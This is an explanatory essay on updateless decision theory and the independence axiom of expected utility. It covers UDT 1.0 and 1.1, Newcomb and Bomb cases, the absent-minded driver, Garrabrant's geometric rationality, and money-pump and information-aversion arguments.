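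Dai's first rule now goes by the name UDT 1.0, and he replaced it with UDT 1.1 in 2010. In the notation of Demski and colleagues, p is the agent's prior, u is utility, π* is the policy she in fact follows, and π*(o) is the action it assigns to observation o. The rules are:

UDT 1.0: on observing o, do the a that maximises E_p[u | π*(o) = a]
UDT 1.1: find the π that maximises E_p[u | π* = π], and on observing o, do π(o)

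After observing o, an EDT agent would choose the action a that maximises E_p[u | π*(o) = a, o]. UDT 1.0 differs only in that the agent does not condition on o, and uses it only to identify which entry in her policy she is filling in. An updateless agent's choice when a coin lands heads can depend on what happens when it lands tails, so updatelessness bears on the independence axiom. It also makes her choices depend heavily on the prior she happens to have.

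UDT 1.1 requires far more calculation than UDT 1.0. According to McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, a UDT 1.0 agent needs to estimate how the world would probably go for each pair of an input and an output, while a UDT 1.1 agent needs to do this for each complete mapping from inputs to outputs. With 30 possible observations and two actions, there are 60 pairs and more than a billion mappings. Once a UDT 1.1 agent has found the best mapping, though, she only has to look up the output for each input.

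Dai accepted this drawback because a UDT 1.0 agent can fail to coordinate with herself. In an example from Demski and colleagues, an agent presses a red or a green button. The experimenter then erases her memory of pressing it, tells her that this is the second round, and asks her to choose again. She gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. She remembers these rules throughout.

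A UDT 1.0 agent considers one round at a time. Suppose her prior treats the two choices as independent and gives probability g to her pressing green in the other round. Then

green: $10 × g
red: $5 × (1 − g)

and she presses red if g is below 1/3. If she reasons like this in both rounds, she leaves with $5. Her pessimistic prior has turned out to be accurate, so she can't even blame a false belief. Game theorists call a result like this a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither of two players (here, the same agent in two rounds) could do better by changing her choice alone.

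A UDT 1.1 agent compares the four policies, which are worth $10 for green twice, $5 for red twice and nothing for either mixture. She presses green twice, whatever she believes about her own habits. A UDT 1.0 agent can also get the $10 if she starts with a suitable prior, such as one on which her two choices will almost certainly match. If the experimenter doesn't tell her which round it is, she observes the same thing in both rounds, so a single choice covers both and she presses green.

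Demski and colleagues still do much of their work with UDT 1.0 because no realistic agent could choose its whole policy in one calculation. They want to know when an agent that decides as it goes would endorse its own later decisions.

### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

In the version of the problem that MacDermott and colleagues use, the agent can see into both boxes. The predictor put the million in the second box if and only if it predicted that she would take only that box upon seeing the million inside. Suppose the first box holds $1,000 as before and the predictor is right 99% of the time. The agent will see the second box either full or empty, and in each case she can take one box or both, so she has four policies.

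| If the box is full | If the box is empty | Value by the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take both | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010 |
| Take one | Take one | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000 |
| Take both | Take one | 0.99 × $0 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $10,010 |

The best policy is to leave the $1,000 when the second box is full and take it when the second box is empty. The prediction concerns only her response to a full box, so she gains nothing by leaving the $1,000 when the box is empty. UDT 1.0 is enough to find this policy, because leaving the $1,000 when the box is full has higher expected utility under the prior, whatever she would do when it is empty.

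Schwarz thinks it is irrational to leave the $1,000. The agent can see the million, and taking both boxes guarantees her $1,000 more. He grants that one-boxers nearly always end up richer, but like other causal decision theorists, he thinks the problem rewards irrationality. Updateless decision theorists reply that the million is in front of her only because the predictor expected her to leave the $1,000, and that a policy should get credit for the situations it brings about.

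An updateful agent might follow the same policies if she took seriously Neal's suggestion that she could be the predictor's simulation. If Omega predicts by simulation, an agent who seems to have seen heads might be a simulation that Omega is running because the coin landed tails. She should then pay if she cares about what the original receives, since there is a fair chance that her payment will earn the original $100.

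Cooper and colleagues study how far this approach extends, beginning with a Newcomb predictor who is right 75% of the time. Such a predictor could toss a coin, simulate the agent on tails, and decide at random whether to fill the opaque box on heads. An agent who gives equal weight to every expected copy of herself puts the probability that she is the simulation at 1/3. One who first divides her belief equally between heads and tails puts it at 1/4. Either probability is easily high enough to make a CDT agent take one box.

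They then drop the assumption that anyone actually runs a simulation. If the predictor's behaviour varies smoothly with the agent's probability of choosing each act, they prove that some beliefs about "which one I am" make CDT permit every policy that is best in advance. CDT may also permit worse policies, so an agent could still settle on one of those, much as the UDT 1.0 agent does with the red button. If the predictor's behaviour can change abruptly, no reasonable way of assigning such beliefs makes CDT always permit the best policy.

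### The Bomb case

MacAskill devised a harder case for anyone who judges acts by the prior. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated her and put a bomb in Left only if the simulation took Right. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent learns from a note that the prediction was Right. She is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor, so she has no reputation to protect.

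Assume that the simulation also saw a bomb and a note. Let D be the sum of money whose loss the agent would consider as bad as burning to death. If she finds Left empty, she takes it and pays nothing. Her two policies for the case in which she sees a bomb then have these values in advance:

take Left: −D × 10⁻²⁴
take Right: −$100 × (1 − 10⁻²⁴)

Left is the better policy unless D exceeds about $10²⁶. If D were a trillion dollars, a policy of taking Left would cost her a trillionth of a dollar on average. She could avoid this conclusion by holding that no chance of such a death, however small, is worth taking to save $100, but that would violate the continuity axiom. An updateless agent whose D is below the threshold therefore takes Left. So does an FDT agent, who reasons that there would be no bomb if her decision function returned "Left".

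But the agent can see the bomb, so she knows that Left will kill her and Right will cost her $100. Under a principle MacAskill calls Guaranteed Payoffs, an agent who is certain what state the world is in, and what each act would bring her, should choose the act with the highest utility. Expected utility theory exists to deal with uncertainty, and this agent has none. CDT and EDT agents choose Right and pay the $100. MacAskill considers FDT's recommendation of Left less plausible than the worst implications of either theory. He adds that the objection doesn't depend on literal certainty, since a similar principle for near certainty would also support it.

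Demski replied that the agent resembles a gambler who took a bet with a one in a trillion trillion chance of losing and lost, which doesn't show that the bet was unwise. The comparison is imperfect, because a gambler can't withdraw the stake once the dice have fallen, whereas the agent can still take Right. Demski's side can answer that being able to withdraw is what costs $100, because an agent who would take Right at this point almost always finds a bomb, while one who would take Left almost never does.

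Demski also holds that anyone who poses a decision problem should be able to say how agents come to be in it. MacAskill's description includes a predictor with an error rate, so it implies probabilities for cases other than the one the agent sees. If someone put a bomb in Left and no prediction were involved, an updateless agent would pay the $100 like anyone else. MacAskill could accept all this and still ask why an agent who knows which case she is in should care about the others. Calculation can't settle this disagreement, which is about whether probabilities she no longer holds can give her a reason to act.

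Wei Dai concedes more to MacAskill in his comment on the case. He points out that the story doesn't specify what the simulation saw. If it saw an empty Left box, it would have taken Left, so an agent who sees a bomb can conclude that the predictor made a mistake. Her response to a bomb had no influence on the prediction, so under UDT too she should take Right. If the simulation did see a bomb, the agent can't tell whether she is the simulation. If she cares only about herself, she could take Right, reasoning that her choice makes no difference to her if she is the simulation, which is about to end anyway, and that Left will burn her if she is real.

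UDT can't accommodate this person, because its utility function ranks histories of the whole world and can't mark one individual in them as "me". In effect, it makes an agent care about her copies. Dai thinks this is acceptable in a design for an AI but a problem for a theory of human choice, since people plausibly have selfish values of this kind.

### Keeping faith with a past self

MacAskill's own suggestion, global CDT, extends the view that one can recommend a disposition and condemn the act it produces. He would apply CDT separately to acts, characters, rules and anything else one might evaluate. In Bomb, this would mean that an agent may do well to become someone who would take Left, but would still be wrong to take it.

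Under a proposal from 2026, the agent keeps both judgements but acts on the first. The argument starts with a predictor that blackmails only people it expects to pay. Everyone agrees that it would be good to have committed in advance to refusing, because then the threat would probably never come. Nobody can list all such situations beforehand, but a person can make one general commitment, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. When she later faces Omega's request or the bomb, she acts out of loyalty to her past self. She may admit that taking Right would be better for her now and still keep her commitment, just as someone may keep a promise that has become inconvenient.

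This yields FDT's recommendations without implying that the agent influences the past, or that burning to death is the rational choice in the ordinary sense. The philosopher Christopher Meacham had already proposed in 2010 that agents should do what they would have bound themselves to do, and *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) lists his proposal as closely related to Dai's theory. But Meacham offered it as an account of rational choice, so it is open to MacAskill's objection, while the commitment reading is not.

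The commitment reading has its own difficulties. Its proponent acknowledges that whether anyone could keep such a commitment in front of a live bomb is a question for psychology. The reading also gives someone who never made the commitment no obvious reason to choose Left. When a reader objected to Dai that even a selfish person would want to bind herself to Left before opening her eyes, he answered that she could reply that she had not done so. UDT still applies to her, because it depends only on what she would have committed to. But there is a fact about that only if her earlier self could have foreseen every situation she might end up in, and *Embedded Agency* treats this requirement as a limit on where UDT makes sense.

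## Do these agents violate the independence axiom?

An updateless agent would keep her $10 if a stranger asked for it. If Omega asks for $10 after the coin lands heads, she pays because of what would have happened on tails. So she seems to prefer keeping the money when that is the whole choice, but paying when the choice is combined with a tails branch. The independence axiom forbids this reversal if the tails branch is the same whether she pays or keeps the money.

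In counterfactual mugging, paying and refusing lead to different outcomes on tails as well as heads, because the agent gains $100 on tails only if she would pay on heads. The independence axiom therefore does not apply. Suppose instead that Omega makes no prediction and gives her $100 on tails whatever she would have done on heads. The two options now have the same outcome on tails. Paying has an expected value of $45 and refusing $50, so an updateless agent keeps her $10, just as she does with the stranger.

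### Choosing a policy and evaluating a branch

A UDT 1.1 agent ranks policies by the expected utility of the lotteries they lead to, and any ranking of lotteries by expected utility satisfies independence. For any lotteries A, B and C, and any p above 0,

EU(pA + (1−p)C) − EU(pB + (1−p)C) = p × (EU(A) − EU(B))

Mixing the same lottery C into both options in the same proportion can't change which option is better, because C's contribution to expected utility cancels in the comparison. This holds however the agent worked out which lottery belongs to which policy, and whether or not a predictor was involved.

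She gives up evaluating each branch on its own after an observation. An updating agent who sees heads picks the best act considering only what can still happen, which is why she refuses Omega. This practice is easy to confuse with independence because both involve ignoring something. An agent who satisfies independence ignores whatever two lotteries have in common, while one who evaluates branches separately ignores everything that did not happen, including things that differ between her options.

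Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, argued in 2022 that expected utility maximisation is a mistake. He said every argument for it that he knows of assumes that an agent who makes an observation stops caring about the worlds where the observation went differently, whereas an updateless agent still cares about them. *On The Independence Axiom* (2026) quotes Garrabrant at length, takes this to mean that updating and the axiom are formally the same thing, and counts updateless decision theory among several lines of research that have converged on rejecting independence.

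An agent can be updateless without violating the independence axiom, since the UDT 1.1 agent never updates and satisfies the axiom. One reader of the essay replied that UDT violates only "common sense independence". Within a branch, the agent may do what a causal decision theorist would call a violation, but she still has a numerical utility function when she chooses her policy. The essayist conceded much of this in a later comment, which separated two questions. The first is how to value a probability distribution over outcomes, which is where the axiom belongs. The second is which distribution an act leads to, which is where CDT, EDT, FDT and UDT disagree. He said that one can combine any answer to the first with any answer to the second. If so, the success of updateless reasoning in Newcomb-like problems is no evidence against the axiom.

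Garrabrant's own position is more modest than the essay's. He accepts that UDT, as usually stated, maximises expected utility. He denies only that a rational agent must have a utility function. UDT could work with any complete and transitive ranking of lotteries, even one that violates independence. The agent would work out which lottery each policy leads to and choose the policy whose lottery she ranks highest. The usual arguments for independence, including a theorem of Peter Hammond's, rely on what the agent will prefer once part of the uncertainty is resolved, but an updateless agent does not consult those later preferences.

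*On The Independence Axiom* discusses an argument that Benja Fallenstein gave in 2012. Fallenstein imagined a genie that surveys every complete table of what to do in every situation and picks the best one on someone's behalf. The genie is choosing policies, yet Fallenstein held that it must obey independence. The argument is that if one of an experiment's two possible results would make a plan seem more attractive than it does now, and the other would make it seem no less attractive, then the plan should already seem more attractive. *On The Independence Axiom* grants that the axiom is nearly trivial for such a genie. This may concede too much, because Fallenstein's principle relies on how the plan would look after each result, and an agent that chooses policies needs a reason to care about that.

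Vladimir Nesov gave Garrabrant a different reply. An agent that chooses one policy, once, from one set of options and under one prior, makes no other choice that could be inconsistent with that one, so the agent doesn't have to satisfy the independence axiom for its choices to be coherent. But Nesov thinks any decision theory should include some kind of coherence, and that updateless theories have a gap because they lack it. He concludes that expected utility theory and updatelessness are both incomplete, and that neither refutes the other.

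### Two copies and two vaccines

The axiom is under more strain when an agent has indexical uncertainty, meaning she knows what the world is like but not which person in it she is, or what time it is. Wei Dai's *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* (2009) appeared two months before he published UDT, and he says the discussion of it helped shape the theory.

In Dai's example, someone copies you in your sleep, and you and the copy wake in identical rooms, each with three buttons. Button A gives vaccine A to whoever presses it, and button B gives vaccine B. Button C gives the person who presses it vaccine A if they are the original and vaccine B if they are the copy. You want at least one of you to receive a vaccine that works. If you don't know which one works, you should press C, because your copy will do the same and you will each receive a different vaccine.

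Now try to treat "I am the original" as an ordinary uncertain state with probability p. Let A stand for "I receive vaccine A" and B for "I receive vaccine B". By independence,

pA + (1−p)A ≻ pB + (1−p)A exactly when pA + (1−p)B ≻ pB + (1−p)B

where ≻ means "is better than". Each side asks whether the original should get A instead of B, with the copy's vaccine held fixed. On the right the copy gets B, so it is better for the original to get A. On the left the copy gets A, so it is not. The equivalence fails.

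The problem comes from reading these expressions as lotteries. In a lottery, p is the chance that A happens and B does not. Here the original and the copy are both vaccinated in the same world, and what you want for one depends on what the other receives. Dai considers describing the consequences globally, so that pressing A gives both of them A and pressing C gives them one of each. If exactly one vaccine works, and each is equally likely to be the one that does, pressing A gives someone the working vaccine half the time and pressing C always does. An expected utility maximiser therefore presses C without violating any axiom. But this calculation doesn't use the probability of being the original, and Dai wonders what people are arguing about when they argue over such probabilities.

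A commenter restated the problem as a coordination game and asked what was interesting about it. In the game, two people in different rooms each have buttons marked "1", "2" and "my room number", and both win $100 if they choose different numbers. Dai replied that the restatement removed the paradox because game theory allows for interaction between players, whereas the standard treatment of indexical uncertainty has the agent assign a probability to each location and average over them. In the same discussion, Nesov suggested evaluating whole strategies and requiring an agent to act the same way in situations she can't tell apart. This is close to what UDT 1.1 does.

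Another commenter worked out a case with amnesia in place of copying. Pressing X pays $100 with probability p. Pressing Y pays $150 with the same probability, but only if Y has not paid already. You press one button, lose your memory of it, and press again in what looks like the same situation, so you press the same button both times. The expected totals are

X: 2p × $100
Y: (1 − (1−p)²) × $150

and X is better whenever p exceeds 2/3. Since $150 is better than $100 and both buttons seem to pay with probability p, it looks as though independence should favour Y at every p. But a given press of Y doesn't pay with probability p. It pays with probability p × (1 − p/2), because half the time it is the second press, and the first may have used up the prize. Once the description of the lotteries is right, the violation disappears.

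### The absent-minded driver

Economists had met the same difficulty in a problem from Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*. A man in a bar is planning his drive home along a highway. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and the second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. When he reaches an exit, he won't know whether it is the first or the second, and he is aware of this in the bar.

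If he must settle on one act, exiting gets him 0 and continuing gets him 1. He can never reach home, since that takes a different act at each junction. But suppose he can randomise afresh at each junction, continuing with probability p. His expected payoff is

p² × 1 + p(1−p) × 4 = 4p − 3p²

which is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Even tossing a fair coin at each junction gets him 1.25.

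An expected utility maximiser is not supposed to gain by randomising, because a mixture of two lotteries is worth the same mixture of their values and so can't be worth more than the better one. This holds if the driver tosses one coin in the bar and follows the result at every junction. He then gets 0 or 1 with equal chances, an average of ½. But randomising afresh at each junction gives him a chance of getting home, which neither fixed policy offers. His payoff is linear in the probabilities of the outcomes, as independence requires, but quadratic in his choice probability at each junction. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) gives the general result that, in any problem of this kind, a strategy's value is a polynomial in its choice probabilities. Piccione and Rubinstein reproduce a proof, which they credit to John Isbell in 1957, that randomising can help only if the agent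 may face what looks like the same situation twice on one path.

So the driver in the bar respects the axiom. Piccione and Rubinstein's puzzle arises when he reaches a junction. He learns nothing there that he didn't expect, since he was certain to reach one. Yet if he intended to continue with probability 2/3, he reaches the first junction on every trip and the second on two trips in three, which suggests a probability of 3/5 that he is now at the first. Write α for that probability. If he reconsiders p for the rest of the journey, his expected payoff is

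α(4p − 3p²) + (1−α)(p + 4(1−p))

and the best p is (7α − 3)/6α. With α at 3/5, that is 1/3. He now wants to continue half as often as he planned, although neither his information nor his tastes have changed. The only plan he wouldn't want to revise in this way is to exit with probability 5/9, which is worth about 1.19 from the bar, less than the 4/3 he could have had.

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any inconsistency. At one junction, they argue, the driver can determine only what he does there. He should hold his behaviour at the other junction fixed, knowing that the same reasoning applies in both places. Suppose he expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other. His options at this one are then worth

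exit: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5
continue: 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5

He is indifferent, so he has no reason to abandon the plan. The companion note *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997) states that the decision that is optimal when planning is also optimal when acting.

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, reply that this assumption is plausible but not compulsory. They ask why the driver should not treat a change of mind now as evidence of what he will do in identical circumstances later. They also describe a driver who can control what happens later. At each junction he runs a program that gives his probability of continuing. He may accept that probability, or replace the program with one that gives a different fixed probability from then on. Suppose the original program gives 2/3 and the replacement gives 1/3. If he believes he would have accepted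 the program at any earlier junction, he expects a payoff of 1.6 from keeping it and 1.8 from replacing it. But a driver who always replaces it does so at the first junction, and averages 1 instead of 4/3. If he knows he always replaces it, he can infer that he is at the first junction, because the original program is still there. Replacing it at that junction is a mistake.

*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) examines two ways to pair a decision theory with a rule for forming beliefs so that the best plan from the bar is also stable at the junction. A CDT driver treats his choice as settling only his present act, as Aumann, Hart and Perry recommend, and he must form his beliefs by counting junctions visited. An EDT driver treats his choice as evidence about what he does at both junctions, including one he may have passed. To form his beliefs, he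 should take the probability of each complete trip and divide it among the junctions on that trip. His expected payoff at a junction is then 4p − 3p² again, so he continues with probability 2/3.

Stability is a weaker property than optimality, since a stable plan can be a poor one, like pressing red twice in the button problem from Demski and colleagues. A UDT 1.1 driver avoids poor stable plans by choosing the p that is best from the standpoint of the bar, which he can do without a value for α. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) defends judging from that standpoint for AI systems and teams, but allows that people may care more about what an act does for their current selves. Piccione and Rubinstein agree that committing to the best plan is "obviously the normative rule of behavior", but they don't think this tells the driver how to reason at the junction. They raise the possibility that he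 should give up maximising expected utility there, because Savage's theory requires states that don't depend on the act, and whether he is at the second junction depends on what he did at the first.

### Geometric rationality

In all these problems, a careful description of the lotteries saves the axiom. Garrabrant has also proposed a way of ranking lotteries that no such description can reconcile with it, at least while the outcomes stay as they are. He calls it geometric rationality. The agent has several utility functions u₁, u₂ and so on, each running from 0 to 1, with weights w₁, w₂ and so on that add up to 1. She ranks a lottery L by

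G(L) = EU₁(L)^w₁ × EU₂(L)^w₂ × …

where EU₁(L) is the expected value of u₁ under L. This is a weighted geometric mean of expected utilities. With a single utility function it reduces to ordinary expected utility, so every von Neumann-Morgenstern agent with utilities on this scale is geometrically rational, but not the other way round.

In Garrabrant's example, a married couple, Alice and Bob, are deciding where to live for the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob may also get a job offer in California, which he would like far better than either city. For Alice, California is about as good as Boston. Garrabrant gives no utilities, so the numbers here were chosen for this report. Alice and Bob have equal weight, so G is the square root of the product of their expected utilities, and comparing the products gives the same ranking as comparing G.

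| | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Boston | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| California | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 80% California, otherwise Atlanta | 0.6 | 0.82 | 0.492 |
| 80% California, otherwise Boston | 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.430 |

If Atlanta and Boston are the only options, the couple choose Boston. But when there is an 80% chance of the job offer, they plan to move to Atlanta if it falls through. This violates independence, because both plans have the same chance of the same result in California, and nobody is predicting anything.

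The couple switch their fallback from Boston to Atlanta because a good chance of California already gives Bob a high expected utility. Choosing Boston would raise his from 0.82 to 0.86, which adds about 5% to the product, while choosing Atlanta raises Alice's from 0.5 to 0.6, which adds 20%. On these numbers, they switch once the chance of California passes one in nine. The couple can also prefer a lottery to each of its prizes, which an expected utility maximiser never does. Without California, they prefer a lottery with a one in four chance of Atlanta and a three in four chance of Boston to a certain move to Boston, because the lottery's product is about 0.156 and Boston's is 0.15.

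The violation requires taking the expectation of each of several utility functions first, and then the geometric mean of the results. If the couple instead took the geometric mean of their utilities for each city first, and then the expectation over cities, they would have a single utility function and would choose Boston with or without the chance of California. A gambler who maximises the geometric mean of his wealth also satisfies independence, because he is maximising the expected logarithm of his wealth.

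Suppose the offer falls through, and the couple can now switch from Atlanta to Boston for a penny. If they updated, they would compare 0.15 with 0.10 and pay. Garrabrant says they would refuse, because they still judge the whole plan, including the 80% chance that Bob would have been in California. A policy of switching would reduce the plan's value from 0.492 to slightly less than 0.430. Had California never been possible, they would have paid the penny. Refusing protects them, since an agent who kept changing her mind in this way could become a money pump. It also makes the couple updateless, but for a different reason from the agent who pays Omega. She pays on heads because doing so earns her money on tails. The couple's move to Atlanta benefits no one in the worlds where Bob got the job. They choose it because they care about how good and bad fortune are distributed across the possibilities.

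One response is to redescribe the outcomes. If "Atlanta after losing the offer" is a different outcome from "Atlanta", Alice and Bob can have an ordinary utility function over the longer list of outcomes and satisfy the axiom. *On The Independence Axiom* objects that redescription can accommodate any behaviour, so the axiom no longer rules anything out. Redescription is also awkward in Alice and Bob's case. They would move to Boston after losing an offer that had a 5% chance, but to Atlanta after losing one that had an 80% chance, so the description of where they live would have to include the odds of something that never happened.

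Other critics doubt that a couple has preferences. John Harsanyi proved in the 1950s that if a group and each of its members satisfy the expected utility axioms, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, then the group must rank lotteries by a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Whatever the weights, the chance of California could not then affect the choice between Atlanta and Boston. On this view, the couple's rule may be a useful compromise between two rational people, but it doesn't describe how a rational agent chooses. Bob could also make them both better off by compensating Alice, if he had anything to offer that was worth a lifetime in the wrong city. Garrabrant assumes that he doesn't, and says that if they could make free transfers at a fixed rate, they should maximise the sum.

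Wei Dai had described a similar bargain between two AI systems. One wants at least 60% of the universe made into paperclips, and the other wants at least 60% made into staples. Both might accept a merger that gave each goal an even chance. But a successor that maximised a weighted sum of their utilities would pursue whichever goal scored higher, so the system that expected to lose would refuse. A reader pointed out that they could toss a coin first and then build an expected utility maximiser for the winner. This gives each goal an even chance without creating an agent that violates independence, though agreeing to toss the coin still does not maximise any weighted sum in which one goal scores higher.

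Garrabrant thinks that a single person can reasonably treat her own conflicting desires as the couple treat each other. He needs this claim for geometric rationality to be an account of rational agency as well as a way to settle disputes. The argument from fairness is weaker for a single person, because Alice has a complaint if every plan favours Bob, but it is less clear that anyone has a complaint when a person neglects one of her own desires.

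## Can an agent that departs from expected utility be exploited?

Garrabrant's couple avoid paying to change their minds because they stick to the plan they thought best at the start. Defenders of the independence axiom doubt that a rational agent can do this. Their main argument, which Peter Hammond put in its standard form in 1988, is that a trader can take money from anyone who violates the axiom.

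Hammond considered decisions made in stages, with chance events between the choices. He imposed two conditions, dynamic consistency and what he called consequentialism, which is unrelated to the ethical theory of that name. Consequentialism in his sense requires an agent to choose at each point by looking only at what can still happen.

Suppose there is a chance p that an agent will have to choose between lotteries A and B, and that otherwise she gets C. Planning to choose A gives her the mixture pA + (1−p)C, and planning to choose B gives her the mixture pB + (1−p)C. If the choice arises, C is no longer possible, so a consequentialist chooses as if she had been offered only A and B. If she is also dynamically consistent, her plan agrees with that choice. She must therefore rank the two mixtures as she ranks A and B, whatever C is, which is the independence axiom.

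*On The Independence Axiom* points out that an agent could keep dynamic consistency and give up consequentialism instead. An updateless agent does this when she pays Omega, so Hammond's theorem gives her no reason to satisfy independence.

### Trading with someone who has the Allais preferences

The Allais preferences show what can go wrong for an agent who keeps consequentialism but violates independence. *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory* (Gustafsson 2020) uses Allais's original probabilities, which can be represented by 100 numbered tickets.

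| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $1m | $1m | $1m |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $5m | $1m |
| Gamble 3 | $1m | $1m | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $5m | $0 |

Many people prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. Now suppose the draw has two stages, and the organiser first announces whether the ticket is one of the first 11. If it is, the choice between Gambles 3 and 4 becomes a choice between a sure million and a 10 in 11 chance of $5m. Someone who likes certainty enough to prefer Gamble 1 will probably want the sure million here too. She then prefers Gamble 4 before the announcement and the prize from Gamble 3 after it. (If she would rather take the risk at this point, a trader can use the same methods on her preference for Gamble 1.)

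A trader could exploit her in two ways. In the first, she starts with Gamble 3, and the trader offers to replace it with Gamble 4 for $100. If the ticket turns out to be one of the first 11, the trader offers her the sure million for another $100. If she accepts both offers, she ends up with what Gamble 3 would have paid, less $200 if the ticket is one of the first 11 and less $100 otherwise. In the second, she starts with Gamble 4, and the trader promises to let her swap it for the sure million for free if the ticket is one of the first 11. The trader will cancel that offer if she pays $100 now.

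Her choices depend on how she handles the conflict between her earlier and later preferences. A naive chooser picks the plan that looks best now without asking whether she will follow it. A sophisticated chooser predicts her later choices, working back from the last one, and takes them as given. A resolute chooser adopts the plan that is best at the outset and carries it out.

| | Trader sells Gamble 4, then the million | Trader charges $100 to cancel the offer |
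|---|---|---|
| Naive | Loses $100 or $200 | Pays nothing, but ends up taking the million |
| Sophisticated | Refuses the first trade | Loses $100 |
| Resolute | Pays $100 for Gamble 4 and keeps it | Pays nothing and keeps Gamble 4 |

The sophisticated chooser loses $100 because she foresees that if she leaves the offer open, she will take the million, which turns her Gamble 4 into Gamble 3. She would rather pay $100 to keep Gamble 4. But she could have kept it for free by refusing to pay and then refusing the exchange.

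*On The Independence Axiom* originally described sophisticated choosers as immune to money pumps, because they never make a series of trades that they later undo. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that a money pump is usually defined as any arrangement in which an agent pays for something it could have kept for free, despite knowing in advance what it would be offered, and the essayist accepted the correction. By this definition, the first arrangement is a money pump for the naive chooser, and the second is one for the sophisticated chooser. Neither is a money pump for the resolute chooser, because the $100 she pays in the first buys her a gamble she prefers.

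These trades work only if the agent has a preference between the sure million and the 10 in 11 chance of $5m. Gustafsson generalises an argument by Howard Raiffa that works without such a preference. A fair coin toss determines whether she will choose between Gambles 1 and 2 or between Gambles 3 and 4, and she must pay a small fee to get her favourite in each pair. She pays for Gamble 1 in the first pair and Gamble 4 in the second. Before the toss, this gives her a 5% chance of $5m, a 50% chance of $1m and a 45% chance of nothing, less the fee. Choosing Gambles 2 and 3 would have given her the same chances with no fee.

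### Why not keep to the plan?

Gustafsson's arguments rely on the principle that whether a choice is rational can't depend on parts of the decision tree the agent can no longer reach, which is close to Hammond's consequentialism. Resolute choosers reject this principle. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson examines six accounts of how someone might be resolute, and he thinks all of them fail.

Gustafsson considers it irrational for the resolute chooser to keep Gamble 4 if she would prefer the million once the ticket turns out to be one of the first 11. Her preferences already take account of everything she cares about, and the benefits that led her to adopt the plan no longer count in favour of following it. If adopting the plan changes her preferences so that she no longer wants the million, she escapes the trader by giving up the preferences she was trying to defend. If adopting the plan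 instead makes her unable to deviate from it, she has used an option that was missing from the original problem. The trader could add that option at a price too high for her to pay.

She might also care about keeping to her plans for its own sake, so that "the million, after breaking my plan" is a worse outcome for her than "the million". Gustafsson replies that the plan is a sunk cost by then. He allows two outcomes to count as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other, and he denies that this preference can be rational. He gives the same answer to people who defend the Allais preferences by redescribing the outcomes.

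An updateless agent has a different defence, because she ranks only whole policies and judges them by her prior. After the announcement, she still counts the 89 tickets it ruled out, so she still ranks the policy of keeping Gamble 4 above the policy of taking the million. Her preferences haven't changed, so she has no contrary preference to override. *On The Independence Axiom* gives a similar answer for an investor who judges a whole series of bets by its long-run growth rate.

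This avoids Gustafsson's dilemma, but the agent's choice depends on things that did not happen. If someone had offered her a choice between the million and the 10 in 11 chance without an earlier lottery, she would have taken the million. A reader of the essay objected that money pumps are bad because they leave the agent with less than she could have had, and that an agent who gives up consequentialism also ends up with less. An updateless agent can reply that she gets the lottery she ranks highest under her prior.

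That reply is more persuasive in counterfactual mugging than here. Paying Omega on heads earns the agent money on tails, but keeping Gamble 4 gains her nothing if the ticket is one of the other 89, which pay nothing whatever she does. Someone can therefore accept updateless reasoning about predictors and still find the Allais preferences unreasonable. But Gustafsson's objections also apply to a UDT 1.1 agent who maximises expected utility, because she too lets her choice depend on branches she can no longer reach.

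### Refusing free information

Wakker (1988) argues in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information* that anyone who violates independence will sometimes refuse free information. Suppose someone with the Allais preferences has to choose between Gambles 3 and 4, and may first ask whether the ticket is one of the first 11. If she doesn't ask, she will take Gamble 4. If she asks and the answer is yes, she will take the million. If the answer is no, she gets nothing whichever gamble she chooses. Asking therefore amounts to choosing Gamble 3, which she likes less, so she prefers not to know. In ordinary problems, an expected utility maximiser never has this reason to avoid information.

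Wakker avoids assuming dynamic consistency, which is so close to independence that assuming it would make the argument worthless. He assumes only that the agent will act on her later preferences and can foresee that she will. The argument doesn't apply to a resolute chooser, who keeps Gamble 4 whatever she learns.

Sobel (1989), in *Commentaries on “Nonexpected utility as aversion of information”*, objected that the result depends on a single chance event deciding both lotteries. If Gambles 3 and 4 have separate draws, each has an 11% chance of still being able to pay after its first stage, so the chance that at least one can is about 21%. An agent who learns both first-stage results can pick a gamble that is still able to pay, so she may well want the information even if she violates independence. Sobel concludes that a violator will refuse information in some situations but not all. Wakker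 answered that he had meant to claim no more than this.

The economist David Kelsey, commenting alongside Sobel, questioned whether refusing information is always irrational. He imagined a test for a gene that causes death at around 40. Someone might decline the test to avoid living with the knowledge, even if the result would not change what she could do. Wakker replied that the knowledge changes how good her life is, and that the description of the outcomes should include this. He had already conceded that such replies can make his argument look circular, since he can explain any refusal by saying that the information changed something else.

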